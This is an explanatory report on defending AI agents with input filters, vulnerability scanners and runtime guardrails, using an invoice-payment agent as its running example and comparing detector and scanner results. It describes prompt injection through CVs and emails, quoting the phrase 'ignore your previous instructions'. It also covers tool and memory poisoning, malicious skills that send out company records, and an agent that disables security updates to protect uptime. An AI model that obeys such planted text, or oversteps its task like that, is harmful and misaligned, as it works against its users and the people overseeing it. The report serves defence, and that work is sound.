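# Input filtering, vulnerability scanning and runtime guardrails as security controls for AI agents

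## What is an AI agent, and where do the three controls act?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, whereas an agent with an email tool can send it directly. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process routine paperwork. To do this work, agents read text from strangers, load add-ons that other people wrote, and have access to real systems.

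Three kinds of technical control aim to keep that combination safe. An input filter checks text before the agent's model acts on it. Before deployment, a vulnerability scanner examines the agent's components or probes the agent with test attacks. A runtime guardrail checks what the agent does while it works. Following an agent through a single request shows where each control acts.

### One request, step by step

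Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices, an example also used in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers. The agent's data are emailed invoices and related correspondence, the company's purchase orders (its records of what it agreed to buy) and its vendor records, which hold each supplier's contact and bank account details. The agent has four tools: one searches the mailbox, one looks up purchase orders, one looks up vendor records, and one submits payments.

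An employee asks the agent to process this morning's invoice from the stationery supplier. The message goes first to the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions and context and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents use the same basic cycle.

The harness assembles a prompt, a long text containing the standing instructions, the employee's message and a list of available tools with their names, descriptions and parameters. The model responds with more text, which is either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function. In this example, the first tool call would name the mailbox tool and give the supplier's name as a search term. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the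 model. The model might then request the purchase order, followed by the vendor record. If the amounts match, it calls the payment tool with an account number and a sum. The cycle ends when the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool call. Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens.

So the model never accesses the bank directly. It produces a request, and other software decides whether to carry it out. A guardrail can act between the request and its execution. Tool results matter just as much as requests, because every result goes back into the prompt, and some are text that an outsider wrote.

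*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. The invoice agent has three retrieval tools and one execution tool. Either kind would be fairly low-risk alone, but the combination lets a stranger's email feed into a process that moves money.

### MCP servers and skills

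Few companies write every tool themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, and a program that offers tools this way is called an MCP server. The maker of the company's accounting software might run one that offers the purchase-order and vendor lookups. In MCP, a tool call is a short message. For example, a sample message published with the July 2026 version calls a tool named "search" to look for the word "otters" (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

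The maintainers of MCP say its main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, contributed it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's directory listed over 950 MCP servers by summer 2026, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Text from an MCP server enters the prompt first as descriptions of its tools and later as the results those tools return. Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools during a conversation, so the descriptions may change too.

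A skill gives an agent know-how instead of a connection. According to the Agent Skills documentation, it is a folder with one required file of written instructions and optional scripts, reference documents and templates. At start-up the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. When a task matches a description, the agent loads the full instructions into the prompt, follows them and runs any scripts the task needs. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the company gave it to the same foundation in October 2026.

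The invoice agent might load a skill, a file that explains how the company matches invoices to orders. Unlike a supplier's email, a skill contains instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so an attacker who writes a malicious skill doesn't need to trick the agent into following them.

### Why a model can take data for instructions

By the time the invoice agent reaches its payment step, one prompt holds the company's rules, the tool descriptions, the skill and an email from outside. Older software keeps such material separate. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and the database would run them. Programmers learned to send the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database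 engine cannot interpret the entry as a command. A language model has no way to separate them like this, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system in which a model scores CVs against a job's requirements. An applicant hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. This is indirect prompt injection, because the applicant had no access to the system and only wrote a document that it later processed. Typing the same line into the system's own input box would be direct injection. Agents that handle outside documents are especially exposed to the indirect form. For example, anyone who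 can email the accounts department can attempt it on the invoice agent.

Developers do try to mark the difference. A harness labels each part of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool output, and developers train models to give some roles more weight than others. Developers may also put delimiters around outside text and add a warning not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* describes these as helpful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

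According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), the open problem is getting the model to treat text differently because of the label above it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests why labels have so little effect. It describes small classifiers, trained on models' internal states, that measure which role a model assigns to a passage. The assigned role depended far more on the passage's style than on its label, so web page text that sounded like a user's request registered as one. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

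Later models may do better on that measure. But David C suggests that prompt injection may never be fixed completely, as injection attacks on databases were, because every remedy so far adds a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in. Either way, a company that deploys an agent today should plan for some injections to succeed.

### Other ways a deployment goes wrong

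A component can itself be malicious or insecure. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026 guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns of attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones. It also warns that components from honest developers can contain security holes. Kim and colleagues also describe tool poisoning, in which an attacker writes instructions into a tool's name or description. Those instructions can reach the model as soon as the harness lists the tool, before the tool is called.

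An attacker with stolen credentials doesn't need to fool a model. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and anyone who copies one can impersonate the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners blame keys that never change, are shared by several agents, or are poorly protected. Willison says one advantage of MCP is that it makes it easier to handle logins without giving the agent direct access to the keys.

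Excessive access makes all of this more damaging. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and can alter contracts and approve payments. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its work requires. The invoice agent needs to read vendor records to check a bank account number but doesn't need to edit them, so its lookup tool should not allow editing.

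An agent can also do damage without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they force restarts. The invoice agent might pay one bill twice because the supplier sent a reminder with a new date on it. In that case, all the text is honest and no component is flawed. The payment system may also permit both payments, even though the company authorised only one.

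### Where the controls stand

The three controls act at different points in the agent's life:

| Control | When it acts | What it examines | In the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner | Before use | Components, or the agent's responses to test attacks | The accounting MCP server and the invoice-matching skill |
| Input filter | As text comes in | Messages, documents and tool results | The supplier's email and its attachment |
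| Runtime guardrail | As the agent acts | Proposed tool calls, outputs and sequences of steps | The payment call, before the harness runs it |

The agent's cycle complicates this order because text comes in at every turn. A filter that checked only the employee's opening request would miss the supplier's email. Updates can also change components, for example by allowing a connector that could only read data to write it too. OpenAI advises companies to keep such new functions switched off until the responsible person has reviewed them, and cautions in the same guide that scanning does not replace enforcement while the agent runs.

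Guardrails can sit outside the harness. For example, a company can place a gateway between its agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers they use. The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a header outside the message body, so a gateway can use the name to decide whether to let a call through. To enforce a rule about payment amounts, the gateway would still have to read the arguments in the body.

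The meaning of "guardrail" varies between sources. Products and papers often use it to include input filters. Bolin uses it for any restrictions that an MCP server's tools impose on themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list prompt injection filters separately, but their "guardrails" include deny lists, anomaly detection and rule-based filtering. From here on, this report uses "guardrail" to mean a check on the agent's proposed actions, outputs or sequence of steps while it works. A check on incoming text is an input filter, even if the vendor calls it something else.

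### Detection and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well any of these controls tells hostile items from harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of hostile items that the control flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Neither number means much alone, since a filter that flagged every email would have a perfect detection rate but would also flag every harmless email.

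A filter's usefulness also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose, with invented figures, that the invoice agent's mailbox receives 10,000 messages a month, 10 of them hostile, and that its filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter catches nine of the hostile messages and passes one to the model. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. A clerk who reviews the flagged messages will open about eleven harmless ones for every attack and will not see the attack that the filter missed.

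## How does an input filter work, and how much does it catch?

The mailbox example used an invented detection rate of 90% and an invented false positive rate of 1%. In tests from 2025 and 2026, some real filters flagged nearly everything, hostile or not, and others missed nine attacks in ten. Much of the difference comes from the kind of text developers used to train each filter, and from how high a score the company requires before it treats a text as hostile.

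### From incoming text to a decision

*Secure agent inputs and outputs*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, lists the routes by which text reaches an agent: users' messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents, retrieved documents and web pages, and the agent's own stored memory. It recommends a check on every route, and warns that companies often check users' messages rigorously but do little to check the others, which attackers target most. Memory is easy to overlook because it looks like the agent's own work, but Kim and colleagues count memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions or false facts in an agent's stored records, among six main lines of attack.

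Suppose the mailbox tool returns the stationery supplier's email. Before adding it to the prompt, the harness passes it to a detector, which gives it a score, usually between 0 and 1. A higher score means the email looks more like an injection. Many detectors accept only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time. Meta's documentation for its Prompt Guard detectors tells users to split longer text into pieces. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen detectors, following each developer's instructions. For most of the detectors other than Prompt Guard, the software dropped any text beyond the limit, so a filter set up that way never scores the end of a long contract.

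The software then compares the score with a threshold. Text that scores below the threshold goes into the prompt. If the text scores above it, the harness can withhold the text, stop the task and ask a person, or cut out the suspicious passage and pass on the rest. Cutting lets more tasks finish, but it only works if the detector can locate the hostile passage as well as flag the text.

Some filters send suspicious tool results to a slower check, such as a second language model that reads the whole conversation, instead of blocking them directly. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, put the time for this second check at around one second per item. A false alarm then wastes a second of computing, whereas a false alarm from a filter that blocks directly may prevent the user's task from being completed.

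### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a list of patterns that flags any text containing a phrase such as "ignore your previous instructions". Pattern rules are fast, and it is always clear why one fired. However, they miss any rewording the list doesn't cover, and they also flag a security newsletter that quotes the phrase as a warning.

A fine-tuned classifier learns from examples instead. Developers train a small language model on texts labelled hostile or harmless until its scores separate the two groups. Prompt Guard 2 works this way, as do the detectors from the companies ProtectAI and Deepset. These models have well under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so they can score every tool result with little computation. Their weakness is that they learn whatever separates the hostile examples from the harmless ones, which may be something other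 than hostility.

A larger language model can also act as a judge. The harness sends it the tool result with a question, such as whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. This needs no training, but the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried several wordings with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, on about 10,000 prompts. With a plain question, the judge detected 11% of indirect injections and falsely flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. Adding three worked examples to the question raised detection to 46% and false alarms to 3.5%. When told to act as a security analyst, the model detected 93% but also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts, including 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset. When told to reason step by step, it ran out of room before giving a verdict on hostile text.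 A newer or larger judge might do better, but a company would still have to test its exact wording.

A probe works from inside the agent's own model. As the model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe takes the list h from one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score:

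score = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already done the heavy computation, so the probe adds very little. But the probe needs access to the model's internals, which the developer of a closed model has but a company renting it over the internet doesn't. Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document published with the model, that it runs such probes on tool results across many of its products.

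### Tests on unfamiliar data

Developers usually test a detector by mixing several datasets, training it on most of the mixture and testing it on the rest. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, argues that this overstates how well the detector works, because the test items come from the same sources as the training items. Fomin's study uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including indirect injections, jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its safety rules), openly harmful requests and ordinary harmless text.

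Fomin trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect hostile prompts, first in the usual way and then with one dataset left out. Fomin tested the second version only on the omitted dataset and repeated this for each dataset in turn. The results are given as AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random hostile prompt higher than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the stricter one, so the chance of ranking a pair the wrong way round rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

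The likely reason is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A simple classifier trained on features of the model's activations could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Many of the datasets are entirely hostile or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset is often enough to classify the prompt. One harmless dataset, made up of emails from the former energy company Enron, is especially relevant to the invoice agent because it contains business email. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when Enron was left out. Fomin tried seven standard remedies for this kind of problem, and none improved overall accuracy on the omitted datasets by as much as one percentage point. Detection also varied with the underlying model. On one set of attacks hidden in tool responses, the Llama probe detected 98.9%, while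 a probe on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

The study also tested ready-made detectors on the same material. ProtectAI's second-version detector caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts, so a hostile text was only about twice as likely as a harmless one to trigger it. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and flagged only 0.4% of harmless prompts.

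Kale and Vishwanath found another shortcut that testing on held-out data does not expose. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications while attackers plant instructions in the data. Probes are usually trained to distinguish moments just after an agent has read an injection from other moments in the same attacked run. The two kinds of moment also differ in how far the task has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A formula using only seven such measurements, including the step number and the length of the latest tool output, told them apart with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98, without using the text itself or the model's activations.

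To test what probes had learned, Kale and Vishwanath built two kinds of harmless comparison case. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but carries a harmless notice. Across six open models, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes. Adding such cases to the training data removed most of the shortcut, cutting those figures to 17% and 11%. In applications absent from training, the improved probes raised even fewer false alarms on both, but they flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the ordinary probes.

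Filters for harmful requests show a similar drop on new material. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models on 1,445 prompts. Vendors call these models guardrails, but they count as input filters here because they check requests. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 prompts written for the study. One of IBM's models dropped by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the models may have been trained on the public prompts. The new prompts also disguised harmful requests more subtly, for example as research projects or corporate assignments, so some of the drop is probably because they were harder to classify.

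Young's test concerns people who ask a model for harmful content and does not involve agents or tool results. However, two of the ten models sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, a failure that matters for any language model used as a filter.

### Results on an agent's own tool outputs

An agent's filter mostly handles records, lists and confirmations, which look different from the prompts in these collections. Liu tested detectors on this kind of tool output. AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, both include the sequence of tool calls that solves each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model and recorded the outputs, which were harmless because nobody had tampered with the data. For the hostile set, Liu planted attacks in the data, ran the same calls again and labelled the changed outputs as injected.

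The table gives results for some of the detectors. The two false-alarm columns use each developer's default threshold. The three attack columns use a stricter comparison, in which Liu set each threshold so that 1% of the harmless items in that test triggered an alarm. BIPIA is an older benchmark with attacks inserted into emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
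|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron (2026) | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

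A single benchmark can be misleading. PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA but close to useless on AgentDojo. Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs carrying those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs carrying the other nine, so training on an attack's wording did not help once the surrounding text had changed. Horizon-Labs had trained its detector on instructions hidden in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no copies of the benchmarks' attacks in the five training sources examined. For a company choosing a filter, training on the right kind of input seems to be a better sign than a high score on one benchmark.

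Some of the false alarms were on ordinary text. In one banking task, PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to the password-change tool's entire message, "Password updated." Formatting caused some of the false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% on the test set used for attacks, with almost no loss of detection.

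False alarms also add up over a task. The AgentDojo tasks averaged about 3.5 tool outputs each. If each output independently has a 30.1% chance of triggering an alarm, about 71% of tasks would have at least one (1 − 0.699^3.5). Liu measured 69.1% for ProtectAI. On long tasks, even a low false positive rate can stop a lot of work. Under the same assumption, an agent that reads 100 tool results with a false positive rate of 1% would hit at least one false alarm in about 63% of its tasks (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). Real false alarms tend to cluster on particular kinds of output, so the true share could be lower.

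A company can measure its own false-alarm rate fairly easily by running a candidate filter over its agent's past tool results. This would be more informative than the vendor's published score, because detectors that raised many false alarms on AgentDojo generally did so on τ-bench too, while their false-alarm rates on ordinary prose were a poor guide to either. ProtectAI's detector, for example, flagged only 1.2% of business emails in a separate sample. Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and Liu could not test closed commercial services, so the exact percentages will differ elsewhere.

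### Why most alarms are false

As in the mailbox example, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. To calculate the exact share, let p be the share of incoming texts that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then:

share of alarms that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Fomin's probe detected 68.2% of indirect injections at a false positive rate of about 3.5% on the 10,000-prompt test. At those rates, if an agent reads 10,000 tool results and 10 are hostile, the filter catches about 7 attacks and misses 3. It also stops about 350 of the 9,990 harmless results (9,990 × 0.035), so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real attacks.

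The same calculation with Fomin's other figures gives a rough comparison. The false positive rates come from somewhat different mixtures of harmless text, so small differences in the table mean little.

| Filter | Attacks caught, of 10 | Harmless results stopped, of 9,990 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.8 | 420 | 0.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 10 | 8,232 | 0.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 3.7 | 40 | 8.5% |
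| Judge with three examples | 4.6 | 350 | 1.3% |
| Judge as "security analyst" | 9.3 | 1,888 | 0.5% |
| Probe | 6.8 | 350 | 1.9% |

The share of alarms that are real depends on the attack rate as well as the filter. If 1% of the tool results were hostile instead of 0.1%, the share of the probe's alarms that were real would rise to about 16%. Kale and Vishwanath use 1% in their own cost estimates, and note that it is above published estimates for web pages but close to a published estimate for CVs sent to automated screening. At 0.1%, the probe's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for half of its alarms to be real.

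Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. On Fomin's full collection, the probe caught 66.7% of indirect injections and flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.9, it caught 53.1% and flagged 3.7%. For the 10,000 tool results, the higher threshold would flag about 310 fewer harmless ones and miss one or two more attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do. A company might accept the extra misses for an agent that only summarises newsletters, but not for one that submits payments.

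For some detectors, no threshold separates attacks from harmless outputs well. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught about three-quarters of AgentDojo's attacks and flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of the attacks, because many harmless outputs also had high scores.

Model developers face the same choice with filters against misuse. Anthropic says it gave the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 a wider "safety margin" than those on earlier models, which means they block more harmless requests to let fewer harmful ones through. AWS warns that when a company's filter is too broad, users can lose trust in it, and teams can weaken it or switch it off. It advises companies to keep adjusting thresholds against samples of real traffic that people have labelled.

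A company with no examples of attacks can still set a threshold by scoring a batch of its normal tool results and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed. Kale and Vishwanath tested this in applications that were new to their probes. The ordinary probes flagged a median of 87% of the attacks that had succeeded against the agent, and those with improved training data flagged 74%. The improved probes had an advantage at the default threshold of 0.5. In familiar applications, they sent about 74,000 of every million tool results to the second check, compared with 315,000 for the ordinary probes. If each check takes one second, that is about 21 hours of checking compared with 88.

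### What the text alone cannot settle

Suppose the supplier's email includes the sentence "Please pay this invoice to our new account, shown below." A genuine supplier might write that after changing banks, and so might a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. If the two emails are identical, a detector that uses only the text has to give them the same score. More training can't change this, because the email doesn't contain the fact that separates the two cases. To tell them apart, the company would have to check its vendor records or call the supplier on a number it already holds.

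Some hostile text contains no instructions, so a filter trained to find commands aimed at a model has nothing to detect. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who supply false data, such as a wrong value for a sensitive financial detail, and let the agent use it while doing its normal task. An invoice with a fraudulent account number in the usual box would be one example.

Whether an instruction counts as an injection depends on what the user wanted. Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that asks the agent to do something other than what its user requested. "Forward the March invoices to the auditor" is an attack if it turns up unexpectedly in a supplier's email. It is a legitimate request if the finance director wrote it and the employee has told the agent to handle the director's requests. Office email is full of instructions meant for people, and these are hard to tell apart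 from injections. Ordinary probes flagged a median of 90% of harmless lines such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, and the improved probes still flagged 33%.

Giving the filter the user's request along with the text might improve detection. Liu tried this with two language models as judges. At a 1% false positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, which is useful but below the best dedicated detectors. The small Sheltron classifier can also take the request as an extra input, although its developers do not document that use. Including the request raised its false positive rate on harmless τ-bench outputs from 4.4% to 69.7%.

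The judges' performance also depended on which attacks the question covered. Liu's question was about actions the user had not asked for. On BIPIA, one judge caught 61% to 69% of the attacks involving computer code but only 1% of those that altered how the assistant answered the user's own question. Nearly every method did worst on injected instructions to do an unrelated but harmless task. Apart from PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA material, no detector caught more than 39% of them. Some of these injections may do little damage, but they still make the agent work for someone other than its user.

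Giving the filter the employee's request narrows the problem but does not solve it. The employee asked the agent to pay the stationery supplier, so a payment to a new account matches the task. The filter still cannot determine whether the supplier has changed banks or whether anyone at the company has approved the change.

### The case for using filters anyway

An input filter can be useful without catching every attack. According to Liu, a detector is the easiest defence to deploy because it needs no change to the agent or its model. A company can put one in front of an existing system and replace the detector when a better one appears. The best detectors of 2026 also perform well on attacks in familiar forms. Horizon-Labs and Wolf Defender each caught more than 70% of the attacks on both agent benchmarks with very few false alarms. Prompt Guard 2, a year older, caught more than half.

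Input filters also reduce successful attacks on deployed models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test with Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without probes, 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the scenarios. With probes on tool results, the success rate fell by more than three-quarters, to 2.05%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios, nearly half of the total.

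Those results mostly describe an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with probes in front of it. Another safety classifier often hands requests to Opus 4.8, which served 95% of the Fable 5.1 requests that received a valid response. The July card shows that the benefit of probes also depends on the setting. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight out of 14.

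Anthropic thinks these tests favor the attacker, who trains on the same scenarios and gets many tries. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and they are more likely to be noticed if they try repeatedly. The results are attack success rates, so they don't measure how many harmless tool results the probes flagged. It was also hard to compare laboratories in spring 2026. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score for known attacks on its connectors and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini models.

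Most of the detection rates above come from fixed collections of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that attackers who adapt to a particular defence defeat published detectors in most attempts. Liu therefore treats the rates in the fifteen-detector comparison as upper bounds. Even a small share of missed attacks can be serious for an agent with access to money or private records. Anthropic wrote of its browser extension that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

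## What can vulnerability scanning find before an agent runs?

An input filter has to check the supplier's email as it arrives. But the company chooses the invoice agent's matching skill and accounting server before the agent handles its first bill, so it has time to read their files and test them on dummy data. Vulnerability scanners automate that work. In tests from 2026, they found real weaknesses, but different scanners often flagged different components, and one Cisco scanner's measured detection rate ranged from 2.5% to 91%.

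### Three activities called scanning

Developers scanned software for flaws long before agents existed. A dependency scanner lists the outside packages a program uses, with their versions, and checks each against public databases of known flaws. If the accounting server uses a web library with a published security hole, the scanner flags the library and the developer can install the fixed version. Code scanners check a company's own code for common mistakes, such as a password written into a file. Dependency scanners can't detect flaws that nobody has published, and code scanners mostly ignore ordinary prose, which makes up most of a typical skill.

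Component scanners check skills, and the tool descriptions that MCP servers supply, for written instructions or code that could make an agent act against its user. Cisco makes one scanner for skills and another for MCP servers, and NVIDIA makes a skill scanner called SkillSpector.

Probing tools attack the finished agent instead of reading its parts. For example, NVIDIA's open-source tool garak sends a model many prepared attack prompts and automatically checks the replies for failures. Shade, the automated attacker in Anthropic's tests, does something similar to agents. Probing can reveal problems that appear only when the model, the harness and the tools work together, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thought to try.

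A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because a model may respond differently the next time. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, hid an instruction in an agent's stored conversations and then gave the agent an ordinary task. The agent followed the hidden instruction in 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and in 7 of 12 with GLM-5. If the true chance is one in six, a single test will miss the problem 83% of the time, and five tests will all miss it 40% of the time (0.833^5).

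### How a component scanner reaches a verdict

Suppose the company finds a skill called "invoice-match" in a public registry, made up of a page of instructions and a script. The skill's author tells the agent to run the script on every invoice and promises that it runs entirely on the company's own computer. The script does compare the invoice with the purchase order, but it also opens the file of vendor records and sends a copy to an unfamiliar web address. Scanners have four main ways to catch this.

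Signature matching compares the skill's files with a library of known malicious material, such as fingerprints of whole files, telltale strings of text and the addresses of criminals' servers. The comparison is fast, and an exact match is strong evidence. But if the author of invoice-match wrote the script last week and rented a new address for it, nothing in the library will match.

Static analysis examines code without running it. A simple version searches for risky commands, while a more thorough one follows data through the program. The scanner built by Gandhi and colleagues uses each value's source to label whether a stranger could have chosen the value and whether it is confidential. These two labels stay with the value through assignments and function calls until it reaches an operation that could do harm. For text from a public web page, the scanner allows sending it elsewhere because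 it isn't confidential, but flags running it as a command because a stranger could have chosen it. In invoice-match, the scanner would follow the vendor records from the file to the outgoing request, report a possible disclosure, and leave the case unresolved because the code doesn't show whether the company agreed to send its records to that address.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and script together and notice that the script contradicts what the author promised. Few pattern rules could express that contradiction. The model must receive both files, because the instructions alone look harmless. An attacker may also have written the text to manipulate the model, so Gandhi and colleagues give their reviewer model no tools and tell it to treat the skill as untrusted text.

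Sandboxed execution runs the skill on an isolated machine with dummy data and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts. If invoice-match tries to send the vendor records, the attempt appears in the network log however well the author has disguised the code. But if the script sends them only on the last day of the month, a test on the tenth will not reveal it.

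Every scanner has to turn its findings into a decision to block, warn or pass. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) traced why scanners missed malicious skills and found that those using language models often failed at this step. In 64.3% to 90.4% of their misses, they found something but rated it too low to trigger a block or dismissed it on review. Scanners using static analysis mostly failed to identify the malicious content at all.

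### Three scanners on one registry

The largest comparison of scanners comes from ClawHub, the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The security company Koi Research audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, a count it later raised to 824 as the registry grew.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports results from three kinds of scanner for the versions of 67,453 skills that were current on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of about seventy antivirus engines, looks for known malware and web addresses with a bad reputation. A static analyser looks for patterns such as dangerous commands and exposed passwords. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and stated abilities, partly with a language model, and warns about risks such as excessive access.

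At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry, were flagged by all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. No two scanners shared more than 10.4% of their combined flags, and their agreement after correcting for chance was at most 0.082, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of that disagreement arises because the scanners flag skills at very different rates. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the registry, compared with 7.7% for VirusTotal and 6.6% for the static analyser, so the other two could not have matched most of its flags. It produced 91% of the flags that came from a single scanner. However, it also flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged. VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that the static analyser flagged.

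The pattern also varies with the registry's own classification of each skill. ClawHub labels skills clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means that someone should review the skill before trusting it.

| Registry's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal positive | Static analyser positive | SkillSpector positive | No scanner positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
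| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

Koc and colleagues attribute the reversal between the last two rows to what each scanner inspects. Malware tends to sit in the code files that antivirus engines scan, while excessive access and misleading descriptions show up in the instructions, which SkillSpector scans. A registry that used only SkillSpector would therefore miss most of the 206 malicious skills, and one that used only VirusTotal would miss most of the suspicious ones.

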